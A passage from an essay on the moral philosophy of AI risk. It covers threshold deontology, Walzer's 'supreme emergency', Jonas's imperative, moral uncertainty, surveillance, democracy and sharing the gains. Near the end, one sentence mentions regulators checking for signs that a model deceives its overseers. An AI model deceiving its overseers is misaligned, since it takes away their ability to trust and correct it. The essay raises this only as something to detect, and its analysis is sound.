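This way of thinking is hard to object to, but it settles less than it seems to. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if every ideology needed its own special advice, *f* would be "nothing more than a lookup table". They also want both more safety and speedy progress. A person who hopes AI will save her life has reason to want speed as well as caution, and they give no rule for weighing one against the other. Keeping the old values can also lead to extreme policies. If the world would otherwise fail to coordinate and destroy itself, they want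 somebody to be able to prevent this, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or by suppressing dangerous knowledge. The case for such measures therefore depends on whether the world would destroy itself without them.

One of their footnotes applies to racing. Suppose the arrival of superintelligence gives A and B more reason than usual to harm each other. The general advice would seem to be "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", but nobody would want everyone to follow that, so they leave such advice out. "Race harder" fails in the same way if mutual racing is worse for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a developer whose rival is already racing may still ask what it should do on its own, and they can't answer that question by looking only for advice everyone could welcome.

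### When constraints give way

The two citizens only had to decide how much to spend. The choice is harder when the government can prevent the disaster only by violating somebody's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the stock example, in which a hidden nuclear device will kill people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish, which implies that nobody may torture that person, however many die.

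Most people cannot accept that it would be wrong to torture one innocent person to save a million others. Threshold deontologists hold that moral constraints apply until the harm of obeying them becomes large enough. On this view, someone may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but perhaps may do so to save a thousand. Robert Nozick, who defended rights more strictly than most, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid answering.

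Some versions of threshold deontology set one fixed threshold for how much must be at stake to justify an act that is normally wrong. In others, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Some philosophers also apply thresholds to permissions. People are normally free to pursue their own projects even when they could do more good by giving them up, but that freedom may end when the results of continuing would be terrible enough.

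For AI, this last point matters as much as the torture cases. A developer might argue that the danger of a reckless rival suspends the constraint against putting everyone at risk, while a regulator might argue that the danger of racing suspends the developer's freedom to run its business as it likes. Both appeal to a threshold, which by itself doesn't favour either of them.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, the best-known critic of thresholds, asks in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) why a threshold of a thousand lives shouldn't be nine hundred or two thousand instead. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarizes his worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added in a desperate attempt to protect a theory from counterexamples. This would be a serious fault, because no one is bound by a moral requirement that has no justification.

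Alexander also gives a case that makes the arbitrariness hard to accept. Suppose the threshold is a thousand and 999 people are in danger. Nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But if someone drags one more person into danger, the threshold is met, and it seems he may now kill the innocent person to save all thousand, including the one he dragged in. A developer could do something similar without meaning to, if it increases the danger by racing and then cites that danger as its reason for ignoring the usual constraints. Threshold deontologists could reply that people can't gain permissions from an emergency they created. That seems right, but it is a further rule, and the number of lives at stake doesn't explain it.

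The charge of arbitrariness is weaker than Alexander suggests. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men clearly are. Similarly, eight billion deaths would exceed any threshold that anyone has seriously proposed. Some defenders would set the threshold by widely shared moral judgements, which would at least make it depend less on a philosopher's own choice.

Probability causes more problems. If expected deaths count towards a threshold of a thousand, anything that lowers the risk of extinction by one in eight million meets it. An official could then justify torturing a rival's engineer for a tiny gain in safety, and people who work on AI would have almost no rights left. So disaster has to be reasonably likely if people obey the constraint, and breaking the constraint has to reduce that risk substantially. But Tarsney thinks that cut-offs for probability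 look arbitrary too. A threshold view for AI therefore needs both a number of deaths and a probability, and nobody knows how to choose either, although the view still gives clear answers in extreme cases.

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer tries to describe the extreme cases by looking at history. He takes the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and applies it only to dangers that are both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Even then, nobody may attack innocent people while there are other ways to fight and win.

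Walzer's main example is Britain after the defeat of France in 1940. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could attack Germany. Only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so bombing at night meant bombing cities. Walzer thinks a Nazi victory would have been so terrible, and seemed so close, that British leaders could justify deliberately killing civilians. He calls this wagering a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. In his view, the victims kept their rights, the British overrode those rights, and whoever gave the order bore some guilt.

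He judges the later bombing much more strictly. By the summer of 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany could be beaten in other ways, but the raids got heavier. British bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and most of those civilians died after the emergency had passed.

Walzer's later writing on the subject was, if anything, stricter. *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes him as saying that leaders may not act immorally when the danger is "anything less than communal death". Some critics think the exemption contradicts the rest of Walzer's ethics. Lund (2011) defends it against them in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, partly on the ground that it is so narrow.

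### Whether AI is such an emergency

Human extinction would be grave enough for Walzer's doctrine, since he calls the end of a community a loss greater than any we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself". The doctrine also doesn't seem to require a wicked enemy, because a plague or an asteroid could end a community as thoroughly as an army. But the British could see what the Nazis had already done, whereas the danger from superintelligence is a forecast, and forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds.

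People also disagree about how imminent the danger is. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade makes it close by most standards, and AI is already speeding up AI research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* instead treats AI as a technology whose risks people can manage much as they managed those of earlier ones. It warns that if this view is correct, drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. That is a good reason to prefer measures that would be useful whether or not the view is correct. But AI has improved quickly since the paper was published, so the warning doesn't justify calling the danger remote.

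Defenders of racing can also appeal to supreme emergency. An authoritarian state that reached superintelligence first might rule forever, which is at least as bad as what Churchill feared. They could argue that if this is about to happen, a free country may expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe to prevent it. This argument has the same form as Walzer's about Britain, so we can't use the form to decide whether to race or hold back. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that a country's enemies could use it too. If Americans may race because a Chinese victory would end their way of life, the Chinese may presumably race on the same grounds, and each country's emergency then makes the other's worse.

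Racing does badly on the requirement that nothing else would work, because neither country has seriously offered to slow down if the other does, and the evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first is unclear. The conditions in Walzer's chapter on first strikes also count against racing: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. Boasting by politicians doesn't count, and neither do ordinary arms-race preparations, unless they break a limit both sides have agreed on. By this standard, a rival's new data centre doesn't justify bombing it. A treaty would change that, because secretly breaking it would be a sign of hostile intent in a way that building chips today isn't. The test fits AI imperfectly, though, since a state could endanger the world with a system it can't control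 while wishing nobody harm.

Two other episodes from the Second World War are closer to the AI race than the bombing of Germany. In the first, in the winter of 1939, Churchill wanted to lay mines in the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. He argued that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small countries, so they shouldn't restrict what it could do. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had long known of the British plans, invaded Norway the next day. Walzer thinks Churchill was wrong, because Britain wasn't yet close to defeat and was hoping for a quick success. He also thinks it was for the Norwegians to decide whether the Nazi threat was worth dying for, and that even if they judged badly, this did not turn them into "the resources of the righteous". A country that races to develop AI for the sake of the free world similarly claims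 the right to endanger people in Malawi or Norway who never asked it to race.

The other episode is Hiroshima, where American leaders said the atomic bomb had prevented an even greater slaughter. Walzer answers that the Americans themselves would have carried out much of that slaughter, by firebombing Japanese cities and invading, because they insisted on unconditional surrender. The British in 1940 could argue that the Germans would do something worse if Britain held back, but the worse outcome the Americans cited was one they would have caused themselves, and they could have changed their aims instead. A single AI company that fears its rivals is in something like the British position. The United States as a whole is closer to the American position in 1945, at least when the race is among its own companies, because its government could slow all of them down.

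Restraint in AI development can usually be justified without an emergency. Safety tests, waiting periods and limits on computing power cost companies money, but they don't kill anyone or violate basic rights, and governments routinely impose comparable rules on drug makers. Some proposals go further, such as searching homes for hidden chips or attacking a laboratory abroad. A government that wanted to do either would have to show that the danger was close and that milder measures had failed. It should also say in advance what would end its emergency powers, a rule the British lacked in 1942.

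### Never staking humanity

Walzer leaves ordinary morality in place and allows rare exceptions to it. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argues in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) that technology has made the old ethics inadequate. He reasons that ethics is about action, so when the nature of human action changes, ethics has to change too. Earlier moralists assumed that human nature was fixed and that the effects that mattered were close in time and place. People could now alter the whole planet, and themselves, in ways that would last for generations.

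Jonas's new imperative is to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", in a translation quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004). He also put it as a prohibition. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, the Claremont Review of Books' review of his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he held that people must never make the existence or essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". This prohibition still allows people to risk their own money, and perhaps their own lives.

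Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which forecasters make distant dangers vivid and the rest of us let ourselves feel afraid of them, because people see what something is worth when they might lose it. He thought it would be very unfair to mock those who had raised the alarm if things later turned out well, since they raise it to prevent the disaster. That is true, but it also means that when no disaster comes, we may be unable to tell whether the alarm prevented it or was false.

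Contractualists had trouble explaining what is wrong with preventing future people from existing, because people who never exist have no complaint. Jonas avoids this problem. According to Philosophy World Democracy, he thinks responsibility for future generations can't depend on rights or on reciprocity between people alive at the same time. He models it on a parent's responsibility for a newborn, who can do nothing in return. He also thinks responsible beings should make sure that there will be responsible beings after them. He would not be satisfied if people survived without dignity or purpose, even if they were content, and he thought their failure to protest would be the gravest accusation of all. This concern would apply if AI could one day make everyone happy by managing their lives for them.

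The rule is a strong objection to Bostrom's comparison with surgery, because a developer who launches superintelligence to cure ageing risks all of humanity for an improvement. Jonas disliked the modern assumption that people must improve the human condition whatever the consequences. He considered it a hidden form of pessimism, since it implies that life as it is isn't good enough.

But holding back may also lead to extinction, so if the rule forbids every course of action that might do so, it forbids them all. Maximin had the same problem. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% a year used earlier, the other dangers that superintelligence might end carry an extinction risk of about 9.5% over a century and 18% over two.

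Jonas's supporters could read the rule as an instruction to choose whatever makes extinction least likely. This reading at least gives an answer, which with these numbers would be to wait until superintelligence is much safer and then build it. But the rule would then require any sacrifice for even the smallest reduction in risk. It would also permit a careful developer to race if racing made extinction slightly less likely, which Jonas almost certainly did not intend.

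Or they could say that the rule covers only what people do themselves, so a developer may not stake humanity even if other dangers remain. This fits the gambler better, but it raises the paradox of deontology. If staking humanity is so terrible, why is a careful developer forbidden to do it once to stop three careless ones from doing it? Williams's point that people are specially responsible for their own acts is a plausible answer when the wrong is a lie, but less plausible when everyone will die if the others go ahead.

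A middle reading seems best, under which people may put humanity at risk only to protect it from a greater risk, and never for wealth, knowledge or a longer life. This rules out most of the reasons developers give, including many attractive ones. Developers could still argue that a worse rival would otherwise build the technology first, but they would have to show that this is the greater risk. The rule would also forbid a launch with a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, even if it cured every disease, and few people would go that far. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books asks whether we can safely take our norms simply from the extreme threats we face, and for a risk that small, we probably shouldn't.

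### Deciding without knowing which view is right

A person can reasonably remain unsure whether thresholds make sense, whether Jonas was right, or whether future people count, and still have to decide what to do. If she followed only the view she finds most likely, a view with 51% of her confidence would determine every decision, even if a rival view had the other 49%.

A popular alternative treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A decision-maker scores each option's choiceworthiness under each moral view, which is how strongly that view favours the option. She multiplies each score by her credence in the view (how likely she thinks it is to be true), adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total, called its expected choiceworthiness. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

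Suppose she has 90% credence in a person-affecting view and 10% in the impersonal view, and that both measure value on the same scale. She has three options, and their scores here are invented.

| Option | Person-affecting view (90%) | Impersonal view (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch superintelligence now | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Test for a year, then launch | 9.8 | 600,000 | about 60,009 |
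| Wait five years | 4 | 1,000,000 | about 100,004 |

She should wait five years, although she is 90% sure of a view on which that is the worst option. The impersonal view outweighs it because far more is at stake if the impersonal view is true. Waiting would still be the best option even if her credence in the impersonal view fell to one in 10,000. This resembles the problem of tiny probabilities of vast outcomes, except that here the small probability is that a moral theory is true.

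The method can recommend racing just as easily. Someone might give a little credence to the view that a permanent dictatorship would be a trillion times worse than extinction. If racing made such a dictatorship even slightly less likely, that view could outweigh everything else she believes. Absolute prohibitions are an even bigger problem for the method. If breaking one counts as infinitely bad, a 1% credence in it is enough to decide what she should do, and if she also gives 1% credence to an opposing absolute duty, the sum is undefined.

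One remedy is to rescale each view's scores to run from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best, so that no view wins merely because its numbers are bigger. The three options in the table then score about 0.90, 0.93 and 0.10, and testing for a year wins. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest a similar adjustment for views that have no common scale. In the example, however, the two views do share a scale, and the adjustment discards the information that the choice matters enormously more on one view than on the other.

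Bostrom proposed a different remedy in 2009, the moral parliament. A person unsure which moral view is right imagines a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to her credence in it, here 90 and 10. The delegates bargain and then vote. They bargain as if each proposal's chance of passing equaled its share of the votes, so that the majority can't ignore the minority.

Without a deal, the delegates would therefore expect a 90% chance of launching now and a 10% chance of waiting five years. That is worth 9.4 to the person-affecting delegates and 100,000 to the impersonal ones. Testing for a year is worth 9.8 and 600,000 respectively, so both groups prefer it. Multiplying all the impersonal scores by a thousand wouldn't change this result, because delegates with more at stake don't get more seats. If there were several decisions to make, however, the impersonal delegates could support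 more spending on cures for people alive now in return for longer tests.

The parliament is good at finding options that matter greatly on one view and require little sacrifice on the others. Bostrom and colleagues mention it for this reason when they defend epsilon-magnanimity. It works less well when there is no middle option. If she could only launch now or wait five years, the person-affecting delegates would have nothing to gain from a compromise and would outvote the rest, even if the impersonal view is right and the whole future is lost as a result. Nobody has worked out exactly how the delegates should bargain, and different bargaining rules can give different results.

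Someone also has to allocate the seats. An executive who wants to launch can easily persuade himself that the views in favour deserve most of them, and no procedure he carries out in his own head will correct that. He could publish his credences and the scores behind them before he decides, so that people who don't share his stake in the answer can point out his mistakes.

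## Liberty, democracy, equality and present needs

An executive who published all his moral reasoning might still conclude that everyone should wear a camera, or that his company should run the world until the danger has passed. Most people would object whatever moral theory he had used, because they want privacy, a say in what happens, a fair share of the benefits and help for those who need it now. The danger from AI has different implications for each of these.

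### Liberty and surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The paper's main example is an imagined world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

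Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

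If one person in a million wanted to use a home-made nuclear bomb, there would be 8,000 such people, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter them. The police would have to stop every one of them in advance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

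The warning might come only days or hours before the first attack, so states would need to build the system beforehand, and perhaps keep it on standby. Bostrom admits this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use, and thinks a system designed carefully in calm times might keep states from building a worse one in a panic. He doesn't claim the benefits outweigh the dangers.

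Even a system that wrongly flagged only one person in a thousand would flag eight million innocent people while looking for 8,000 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one person in ten thousand.

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could provide the excuse for a totalitarian world government, which he sees as a catastrophe in itself. In a chapter that Econlib (2008) quotes, he gives a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. In another excerpt, in Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it, but that a regime competing with freer countries has to expose its future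 leaders to outside ideas or fall behind. A world government would have no such rivals. The Cato Institute adds that people it harmed couldn't move to another country.

Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% a century, well below most estimates of the risk from AI. But he made that estimate in 2008, when monitoring everyone would have required a huge number of people. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, no totalitarian state has come close to dominating the world, but AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons may soon make lasting rule possible.

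*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) adds evidence about how governments use emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the Act's provisions still underpin American surveillance. Cremer and Kemp see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks there. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. That study is only suggestive, since badly run governments may both use emergency powers more and handle disasters poorly.

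Bostrom's argument supports monitoring data centres much more than monitoring people. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors can monitor a few companies without watching private homes. In his terms, a race between states also differs from the problem of home-made bombs, because the danger comes from powerful actors with strong incentives, and he concedes that better surveillance of citizens might even make conflict between states worse. The case for watching individuals would become serious if cheaper methods let somebody build a dangerous system at home, which is a good reason to keep such methods from spreading. Bostrom doubts that the world could give up a dangerous technology, but Cremer and Kemp point out that a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research on modifying the weather as a weapon.

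### Democracy and who defines the risk

Cremer and Kemp also ask who gets to say what counts as a catastrophe. They think an outlook they call the techno-utopian approach has dominated the study of existential risk. It combines total utilitarianism, a strong form of longtermism and transhumanism (the view that people should explore ways of living beyond present human biology). On Bostrom's early definitions, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never fulfil its potential. Few people outside this approach would call it that, and in a survey Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists of any kind.

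They want a more varied group of people to study these risks, and citizens' assemblies to decide which are worth taking. They argue that humanity's future belongs to everyone, and that voters are unlikely to approve a policy that might kill a large share of them. They also think that large, varied groups judge hard questions better than small groups of similar experts.

That last claim is true only under certain conditions. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, it will be wrong about 98% of the time. Citizens who all get their information from AI companies could easily be more likely to be wrong than right. An assembly therefore needs its own experts and honest evidence from the companies.

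Bostrom and colleagues worry that during a transition to superintelligence, governments may need to make decisions in far less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty. They also mention the alternative of slowing AI down until ordinary decision-making can keep up. A waiting period between models gives both parliaments and safety researchers time.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe ways in which AI could undermine voting. A system that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would make consent mean very little, unless people had AI advisers of their own. If digital minds could vote, a rich person could make thousands of copies that all voted the same way. A democracy would then have to deny some persons the vote, restrict the making of new ones or let people buy influence. They also ask whether political participation might come to seem quaint if a superintelligence knew everyone's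 preferences better than voters did. But a government that acted on those preferences would still leave people dependent on its goodwill, which is what republican critics of domination object to.

Most Americans now seem to favour more caution with AI. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In a poll the same year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. People might answer differently if the questions mentioned a specific harm from delay, such as a later cure for cancer.

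Opinion also varies between countries. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos in 31 countries. About 54% of people thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. People were most nervous in mainly English-speaking countries and least nervous in Japan, South Korea and Eastern Europe. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what people worldwide would accept.

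### Secrecy and public debate

Public debate can conflict with security. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make the bomb and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. A government that banned the research couldn't give its reasons either, and physicists left without work would have time to guess them.

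Secrecy also protects the people who keep the secrets. The journalist Howard Morland wrote about the workings of the hydrogen bomb in the 1970s because he thought letting a few experts declare topics off limits allowed the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual. Cremer and Kemp make a similar complaint about the Cold War. The threat of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to keep so much military secret that it weakened democratic control. Cremer and Kemp doubt the secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

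Secrecy about dangerous AI need not conflict much with democracy. Voters can decide how much risk to accept, how fast AI should improve or who should control it without knowing how to build a dangerous model. Companies could publish their test results, accidents and estimates of the danger while keeping their models and most sensitive methods secret. Inspectors with security clearance could check the rest. In a few cases, the evidence of a danger would itself be dangerous to publish. The public would then have to trust someone with it, and should be able to remove that person.

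### Equality and the sharing of gains

A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues argue that, in fairness, she is also entitled to a share of the benefits. They propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider making people who endanger others pay for the risk itself, especially when nobody could pay for the harm afterward. They also sensibly warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without rewarding them for benefits to others, would discourage useful work.

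Self-interest also favours sharing, as long as nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries have equal chances of reaching superintelligence first, and that average income will be $200,000 in the winning country and $2,000 in the other. If each doubling of income is worth the same to a person, this gamble is worth as much to her as a guaranteed $20,000. An agreement to share equally would give her $101,000, so both countries should want that agreement now. It would also give them less reason to race, as in Tan's model, where states no longer deployed too early once the loser's share of the prize was large enough.

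Great wealth would make sharing much cheaper. Paying everyone alive $40,000 a year would have taken two to four times what the world produced in 2017, depending on the price adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew fifty to seventy-five times larger, the same payments would take 5% of it. Sharing would also matter more, because wages are spread more evenly than income from capital. If AI replaced most workers, the owners of AI would gain and people who live by their work could lose nearly everything. Someone who opposes high taxes today could consistently support a 5% payment in such a world.

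Promises to share are hard to enforce, because everyone has a reason to make them before the race ends, but the winner then has a reason to break its promise and may be too powerful for anyone to stop. Governments would therefore need to secure the shares early, for example by taking public stakes in AI companies while courts can still enforce them. If a company endangered everyone to build its AI, the payment is closer to a debt than to charity, which is a reply to people who object that a company owns what it builds.

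Bostrom and colleagues also value continuity, meaning that AI shouldn't concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary. This appeals mainly to people already doing well. The girl in Azerbaijan has little reason to want to keep her present place in the world, though she would probably gain more from a guaranteed income than from a small chance of swapping places with a billionaire.

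### A single lead project

A generous income wouldn't protect people from whoever pays it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none. A race to superintelligence could be a similar gamble with much worse odds.

Yet putting one project in charge might make a catastrophe less likely. With fewer competitors, developers are under less pressure to skip precautions. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving one actor an advantage so large that it could step in if the world were about to destroy itself. Bostrom says a single dominant superpower would in theory be enough to address the dangers described by the vulnerable world hypothesis.

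Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race brings a 15% risk of extinction and a 3% risk of permanent tyranny, while a single project brings an 8% risk of extinction and a 13% risk of tyranny. If tyranny is *t* times as bad as extinction, the single project is better when

8 + 13*t* < 15 + 3*t*

which means that *t* must be below 0.7. Someone who counts only living people may well put *t* lower than that, because most victims of a tyranny stay alive and some of them live tolerably. Someone who counts future generations may put it close to 1, or above 1 if the tyranny would make most lives miserable. So people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to merge the projects.

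Tyranny could also last much longer than it used to. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who would obey them, but automated security would let a regime survive without wide support. Dictators also grew old and had to be replaced. Caplan thought the great technological danger was anything that solves this problem of succession, and a cure for ageing would largely solve it.

A single American project would end the race between American companies, but China might see it as a bid for world domination and race harder. An international project would avoid that problem, especially if several governments had to approve each major decision, as in Bostrom's safeguard for surveillance. But any one of them could then block action in an emergency. Shared speed limits and inspections seem better because they remove some of the pressure to race without giving anybody the world's only superintelligence.

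### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Jecker and colleagues argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. In one preliminary study they cite, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They also list invented facts, misinformation, lost creative work and threats to privacy. They see a conflict of interest when technology leaders, who profit from AI, also lead the debate about its ethics. They also object that the people most worried about the far future are mostly white, Western and male, and may overlook what matters elsewhere. In Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, the average household produces no data at all, so AI systems learn nothing about its needs.

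In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender say that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Cremer and Kemp report a deeper worry, which they share with the philosophers Peter Singer and Émile Torres. They fear that if survival and expansion into space matter enough, almost any action can seem justified, and every problem that doesn't threaten those goals can seem irrelevant.

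Torres and Singer are right to criticize the most extreme view, on which a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs almost any present good. But extinction would also kill everyone alive, including the people Jecker and colleagues want to protect. Their reply to longtermists, that people who never exist aren't wronged, partly overlooks this. They also assume, without much argument, that pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change are at least as likely as AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Still, they ask people to consider the danger from AI alongside AI's benefits and other risks, not to ignore it.

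In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read about its immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

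Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers of these headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, readers rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 people. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms were likelier than existential ones.

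This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about how money, laws and regulators' time are divided. A person can rate every danger as serious, but an agency has a limited number of inspectors to divide among them. Years of news coverage might also affect people differently than five headlines do.

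Some measures help with both present harms and catastrophic risk. An agency that can demand a company's records could look for racial bias as well as for signs that a model deceives its overseers. According to an essay in Noema, work on present problems can also reduce long-term risks. Other measures help with only one, such as tracking chips to reduce catastrophic risk or testing face recognition to prevent wrongful arrests. Governments have to fund these separately, and the size of one problem doesn't excuse neglecting the other.

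### Where moral theories agree

How much the danger should change our priorities depends partly on the moral theory. If only people alive today count, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Only a consequentialist who also counts future generations could think that such a small reduction justifies abandoning millions of people who need help today. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points matters a great deal on either view, because it would save about 8 million living people in expectation, roughly as many as malaria kills in thirteen years.

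| Change | Who can accept it | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect large data centres and track advanced chips | Consequentialists, deontologists, contractualists and virtue ethicists | Few people, if inspectors leave individuals alone |
| Tell the public about the dangers and let it help decide which risks to take | Deontologists, contractualists and virtue ethicists, and consequentialists who think it improves decisions | People who think the decisions are too urgent or too technical |
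| Guarantee everyone a share of the gains | All four, for different reasons | Strict defenders of property, unless they see it as payment for risk |
| Watch every individual | Consequentialists who think it would prevent more harm than it causes, and threshold deontologists in an extreme emergency | Most deontologists, and anyone who fears lasting tyranny more |
| Give one project a decisive lead | Consequentialists who think tyranny much less bad than extinction | Anyone who objects to depending on a ruler's goodwill |
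| Abandon people in need for a tiny cut in extinction risk | Consequentialists who hold the impersonal view | Contractualists, and consequentialists who count only living people |

The first three changes get wide support partly because they require very little of most people. A chip maker has to keep better records, a company has to report its accidents, and a very rich society gives up a twentieth of its income. The other three require large sacrifices from people who may never have agreed to them, so anyone who proposes one needs much better evidence that it would work.
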